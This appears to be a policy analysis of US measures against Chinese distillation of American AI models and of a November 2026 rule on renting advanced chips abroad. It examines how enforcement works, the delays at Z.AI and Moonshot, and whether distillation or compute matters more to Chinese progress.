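Anthropic and the think tank SCSP want stronger government action. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked senators in June to penalize bad behaviour by Chinese developers, and in July also called for tighter controls on chips. Anthropic's best argument is that a distiller has a strong incentive to try again after a ban, because a new account costs little and the answers can save a great deal of computing power. American companies can make further attempts more expensive, but they need a government to punish the distiller.

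How much the United States could gain from enforcement depends on how much distilling American models helps Chinese developers. By the simple calculation in the previous section, if enforcement reduced the threefold saving from borrowed knowledge to twofold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall about two months further behind. The effect could be even smaller, because Chinese developers can also learn from open-weight models.

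Uren doubts that enforcement would achieve even this much. He expects the trade in accounts to survive new restrictions because it has many customers besides AI developers. He thinks penalties for named companies are more promising, but that the administration is unlikely to risk its relationship with China over them. He calls semiconductor controls the government's most effective tool and criticizes Kratsios for leaving them out of the April memorandum. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) likewise calls for a policy that connects distillation with access to advanced chips, and for specific ways to hold companies accountable.

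Uren persuasively doubts that distillation can be stopped altogether, but measures that only limit it can still be worthwhile. Stricter account checks might reduce the number of requests a developer can make or force it to rely on second-hand transcripts. The developer would then have to decide whether the remaining benefit was worth the expense.

Toner also accepts that Chinese companies distil American models, but warns against policies that deal only with distillation. She thinks distillation is probably not the main reason they keep up. American companies have also lost secrets to hackers, who breached OpenAI in 2023 and took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers, in April 2026. If a company moves its investigators from cyberattacks to distillation, the country could become less safe. She therefore prefers measures that help against several threats,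 such as sharing intelligence, improving companies' security and clarifying antitrust rules.

Nathan Lambert, who helped train Olmo 3, worries that broad rules would restrict ordinary research. Academics routinely use one model's answers to train another, and Toner says the field mostly accepts this as long as they aren't building a commercial rival. A law that defined distillation as training on another model's output would cover both Olmo 3 and s1, while one limited to fraudulent accounts and hidden identities would cover neither. The narrower definition would also be easier to defend abroad, because it would forbid deception but not a standard technique.

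Chinese officials accuse the US of a double standard because American developers use distillation too. Those developers also trained their models on text from websites and authors who had never agreed to it, and many of those authors are suing them. *The Case for Imposing Costs* acknowledges that this may sometimes have broken the websites' terms. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that learning from another's work without permission is always theft, but a weaker defence of opening thousands of accounts in false names after being refused service. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), who criticize the American measures, see them as a sign of deeper unease about China's progress, especially its open models. That unease may explain some of Washington's interest in distillation, but it doesn't show whether the accusations are true.

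China has also threatened to respond if the United States imposes sanctions, as the state newspaper China Daily reported in July in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Beijing can't do much to OpenAI or Anthropic directly, since they sell almost nothing in China. But it could again restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American industry needs for magnets and electronics. *The Case for Imposing Costs* notes that the United States has very little capacity of its own to separate the heavier ones. A penalty meant to protect a few AI companies could therefore cost carmakers and arms manufacturers more than it saved.

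## Z.AI and Moonshot after the restrictions of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers began to lose access to American chips and to the answers of American models. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, and on 19 November a US rule began to restrict the rental of advanced chips in other countries. By the end of the month Z.AI, the name Zhipu AI uses abroad, was late with its next flagship model, and Moonshot was preparing for a longer wait before its own. These delays are a first, partial test of how well the two companies can do with less outside help.

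### Renting American chips in other countries

A Chinese developer can train a model on Nvidia chips without bringing any into China. A data centre operator in Malaysia, for example, can buy the servers and rent them to the developer, which sends its code and training data over the internet and downloads the finished weights. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up roughly 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 13 hours.

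*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. For years, a data centre could therefore legally rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence.

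CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

By 2026 at least one of the best Chinese models depended on rented chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Alibaba seems to have done the same. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

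### What the November rule covers

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate cloud access directly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a widely perceived gap in the agency's powers that helped the bill pass. The bill hasn't become law, so the November rule controls the chips that go into a data centre, not the rental of those chips through the cloud.

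A supplier now needs a licence to ship or transfer an advanced chip anywhere in the world if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. An operator that bought its servers to rent to European banks would need a licence before renting a large number of them to Moonshot.

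Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Many existing rentals could therefore continue through the winter.

The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. This requirement applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt from the rule's restrictions.

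### How much compute is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the speed score that BIS has used since 2022. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

Cornelißen gives about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The table compares the threshold with some training runs, two of them hypothetical. Like the earlier estimates, they assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100.

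| Training run | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning training | 512 H800s | 8 million | 0.7 |
| Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| Pretraining of Kimi K2.5, if done in three months | about 1,900 H100s | 30 million | 2.5 |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations in three months | about 32,000 H100s | 507 million | 42 |

The rule would barely have affected R1's reasoning training, but it would hinder a modern pretraining run. It limits how many chips a company can use at once, but not how long it can use them. With 700 H100s, a developer could stay under the threshold and still complete Kimi K2.5's pretraining in about eight months. A run of 10²⁶ operations on the same chips would take more than eleven years.

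Reuters' sources say GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, training it would take 48,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 600 H100s and leave no room for the text being processed. A developer can save memory by using less precise numbers, but a data centre just under the threshold would still be a tight fit for a model of this size.

A company could also rent 700 chips in each of several places. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning ones that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Sites sharing one pretraining run would probably count as linked, because their chips have to exchange updates constantly, while sites running separate experiments probably wouldn't. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, since one site can generate attempts while another adjusts the weights,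 and the two only need to exchange text and new copies of the model.

It's also unclear whether a data centre has to add up the compute it rents to all its Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's briefing refers to compute for "companies" and Wiley's to compute for "an entity", though the difference may just be loose wording. If each customer counts separately, one data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese developers.

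### Whether anyone can enforce it

A supplier breaks the new rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and chips often pass through several companies before a developer uses them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, including who owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. Tracing ownership and control is harder than checking where a server is. Chinese developers have already used shell companies and resellers to reach Claude, and could use them to rent chips.

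The exemption for recommendation systems creates a similar problem. The chips a social media company uses to recommend videos can usually train a language model too, and an operator may not know which of the two its customer is using them for.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, shows how slow enforcement can be. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still open when BIS issued the new rule. US officials suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China, whereas renting out chips in Malaysia was generally legal at the time.

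BIS now disputes some of that. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's claims about the legal status of past rentals to Chinese companies are "significant but contestable". If a court disagreed with BIS, the agency might be able to act only against later shipments and changes of use. Existing data centres that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions", which would worry an operator that wants Nvidia's next chips more than one that is content with the chips it has.

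The rule's effect may depend as much on politics as on the law. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told BIS to issue it, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed. President Trump said he understood both sides, and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. An administration worried about such a conflict could grant licences generously or leave the rule largely unenforced.

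Since January, the administration has also been willing to license H200 sales to China itself. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this policy creates ambiguity and enforcement problems. A Chinese company might get a licence to buy H200s for a data centre in Beijing while an operator in Johor is waiting for permission to rent it the same chips.

Enforcement will also depend partly on governments in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and mentioned import restrictions and blacklisting as possible responses. Malaysia plans to warn its data centres about companies on American blacklists, according to The Business Times. Operators there may find it simplest to look for other customers, and some are already approaching American companies. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7% within weeks, from $7.72 an hour at the end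 of October to $7.19. A loss of Chinese demand could explain the drop, though prices move for many other reasons. If it does, the rule is making compute slightly cheaper for American developers while making it scarcer for Chinese ones.

### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.AI had not released GLM-5.5 that month as planned, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The company had then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

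On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4 instead. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. The design is apparently a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. This takes more computation per token but no extra memory for weights, which makes sense for a company short of memory chips. Z.AI's performance claim needs outside tests, but the release shows that the company could keep shipping products while its largest model was late.

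Moonshot is more exposed to the chip rule because it prefers to rent computing power abroad. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it loses all overseas access, it expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more, which would put Kimi K4 around mid-2027. That is the worst case, since Moonshot could still rent below the threshold and operators could still get licences.

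Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent chips in Europe, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The data centre requirement applies there too, but European operators can import chips without a licence, which operators in Malaysia now need. Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, but *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the company's operations thought capacity inside China couldn't cover the shortfall.

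After OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards, Moonshot also began distilling from Google's and Meta's models, whose latest releases had made them attractive substitutes. Safeguards at two companies can therefore make distillation harder without ending it. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed the company's work.

All of this comes from anonymous sources. Z.AI, Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. People inside a company that misses a deadline may prefer to blame Washington or Anthropic rather than their own engineers. The size of GLM-5.5 is another plausible reason for its delay. It has about four times as many weights as the model behind GLM-5.4, so it could have run into trouble even without the restrictions.

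The likely cause of the delay also depends on which stage of training is late. Other models' answers are most useful in post-training, so safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic can explain little of the delay if Z.AI is still pretraining GLM-5.5. They would be a much better explanation if the pretrained model is ready and Z.AI lacks good training data for coding and agent work.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

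People who follow Chinese AI disagreed about this before the delays. One US official calls distillation the main reason for China's progress. Anthropic argued in February that distillation also makes chip controls look less effective than they are.

People close to the Chinese developers describe distillation as one of several factors, along with better methods and the developers' own training. Nathan Lambert thinks its relative importance is shrinking as the role of reinforcement learning grows. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks people have overstated its effect.

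These views imply different things about 2027. If the official is right, Chinese models should fall clearly behind as answers from American models become harder to collect, even when their developers have enough chips. They should fall furthest behind in coding and agent work, where Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax used Claude most. If Anthropic is right, chip controls will also look more effective once Chinese developers have to do without its help.

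If distillation is one factor among several, the safeguards should delay each developer once, while it finds other teacher models and builds more of its own training environments, and then the lag should stop growing. Lambert's view suggests that the safeguards will matter less with each generation of models, while a shortage of chips for reinforcement learning will matter more. On Millidge's view, a developer that kept its chips should hardly slow down.

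The Reuters report contains some evidence for each side. If safeguards delayed GLM-5.5, then Z.AI was getting something useful from American models. But the delay blamed partly on the safeguards was at first only a month or two, while Moonshot expects to lose six months or more if it can no longer rent chips abroad. Taken at face value, the insiders' figures suggest compute is the larger problem. However, they compare losing some answers with losing all rented chips, which is rather unfair to the people who stress distillation.

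Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. That wouldn't settle the argument either, because by Epoch AI's measurements, a nine-month lag would be slightly longer than the average since 2023 and well within the range of earlier lags.

### Why the two restrictions are hard to separate

The safeguards and the chip rule arrived so close together that either could explain slower progress in 2027. By the earlier estimates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 11 months behind if it lost a threefold compute saving from distillation and 13 months behind if it lost access to new chips. Benchmarks and release dates are far too noisy to detect a two-month difference. Real losses would also be smaller, since Moonshot can still distill from other models and rent some chips.

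The two losses also make each other worse. In this calculation, losing distillation adds 5 months for a developer whose chip supply is growing and 12 months for one whose supply has stopped. A company without good example answers can partly compensate with more reinforcement learning, but only if it has the chips. There may be no single answer to how much distillation contributes, because that depends on the company's compute.

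Z.AI's November target was already in trouble when the chip rule took effect, and existing rentals don't need licences until February, so the rule itself can hardly have caused the first part of the delay. But the supply of chips had begun to tighten before then. Faisal reports that about a week before the rule, Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The Information reported that Moonshot also gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

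In 2027, comparing the two companies will be more useful than comparing dates. Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, while Moonshot relies more on rented compute. If both fall behind by similar amounts, the safeguards are a plausible cause. If Moonshot falls much further behind, the chip rule is the more likely cause. However, two companies are a small sample, and Z.AI apparently needs some overseas compute too.

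Open-weight models offer a more direct test. When a developer also publishes the pretrained version, researchers can measure how well it predicts text before post-training. A shortage of chips should make these pretrained models worse than expected, while a shortage of answers from American models should leave them mostly unaffected and weaken coding and agent work after post-training. The test would work best if Z.AI and Moonshot continue to release their weights and describe their training, which neither has to do.

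Faster progress at American labs is a third cause that could widen the gap, even without any restriction. OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, and AI is helping Anthropic with its research. If American models pull ahead in 2027, supporters of both restrictions will be tempted to take the credit. A fairer test is whether Chinese models improve more slowly than they did before the autumn of 2026.

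### A stronger push for Chinese chips and data

Restrictions can also speed up the search for replacements. Moonshot, for example, had preferred to rent Nvidia chips while it could, but plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Training a large model on chips from Huawei's Ascend line or a rival would give the chipmaker a demanding customer to find faults in its software. DeepSeek's failed attempt at such training in 2025 suggests that Chinese chipmakers badly need customers like this.

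In the short run, extra demand won't produce many extra chips, because Huawei and SMIC are already short of capacity. If Moonshot gets more Ascend chips in early 2027, another Chinese developer will probably get fewer, and all of them may pay more. The November rule also makes it harder for chip designers in the affected countries to use foreign foundries for advanced chips, so more of these designers will turn to SMIC.

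The effect over several years could be larger. Steady orders help Chinese manufacturers pay for new plants and better memory, and software written for Chinese chips remains useful when better ones arrive. But China's government was pushing hard for domestic chips long before the rental rule, so one more restriction probably changes official policy very little. It affects companies like Moonshot more, because they had a good alternative to domestic chips and may now lose it.

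A developer that can't easily collect transcripts from Claude has more reason to pay experts, build its own training environments and use reinforcement learning. This costs more at first, but the developer can reuse the tasks for its next model, and it won't lose them if Anthropic closes its account. In the meantime, the developer can still use open-weight models as teachers, except for skills that only the best American models have.

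This push could make the restrictions self-defeating, depending on how long the replacements take. If AI progress in the next year or two matters most, a six-month delay helps the United States a lot, even if it leads to better Chinese chips in 2030. But if the competition lasts for decades, a larger Chinese chip industry could hurt the United States more than the delay helped. Anthropic's case for controls is closer to the first view, since the company expects very capable AI soon. It is too early to tell from what happened at Z.AI and Moonshot which view is right, because a new chip plant takes years to build and the rule had been in force for one week when Reuters reported the companies' delays.
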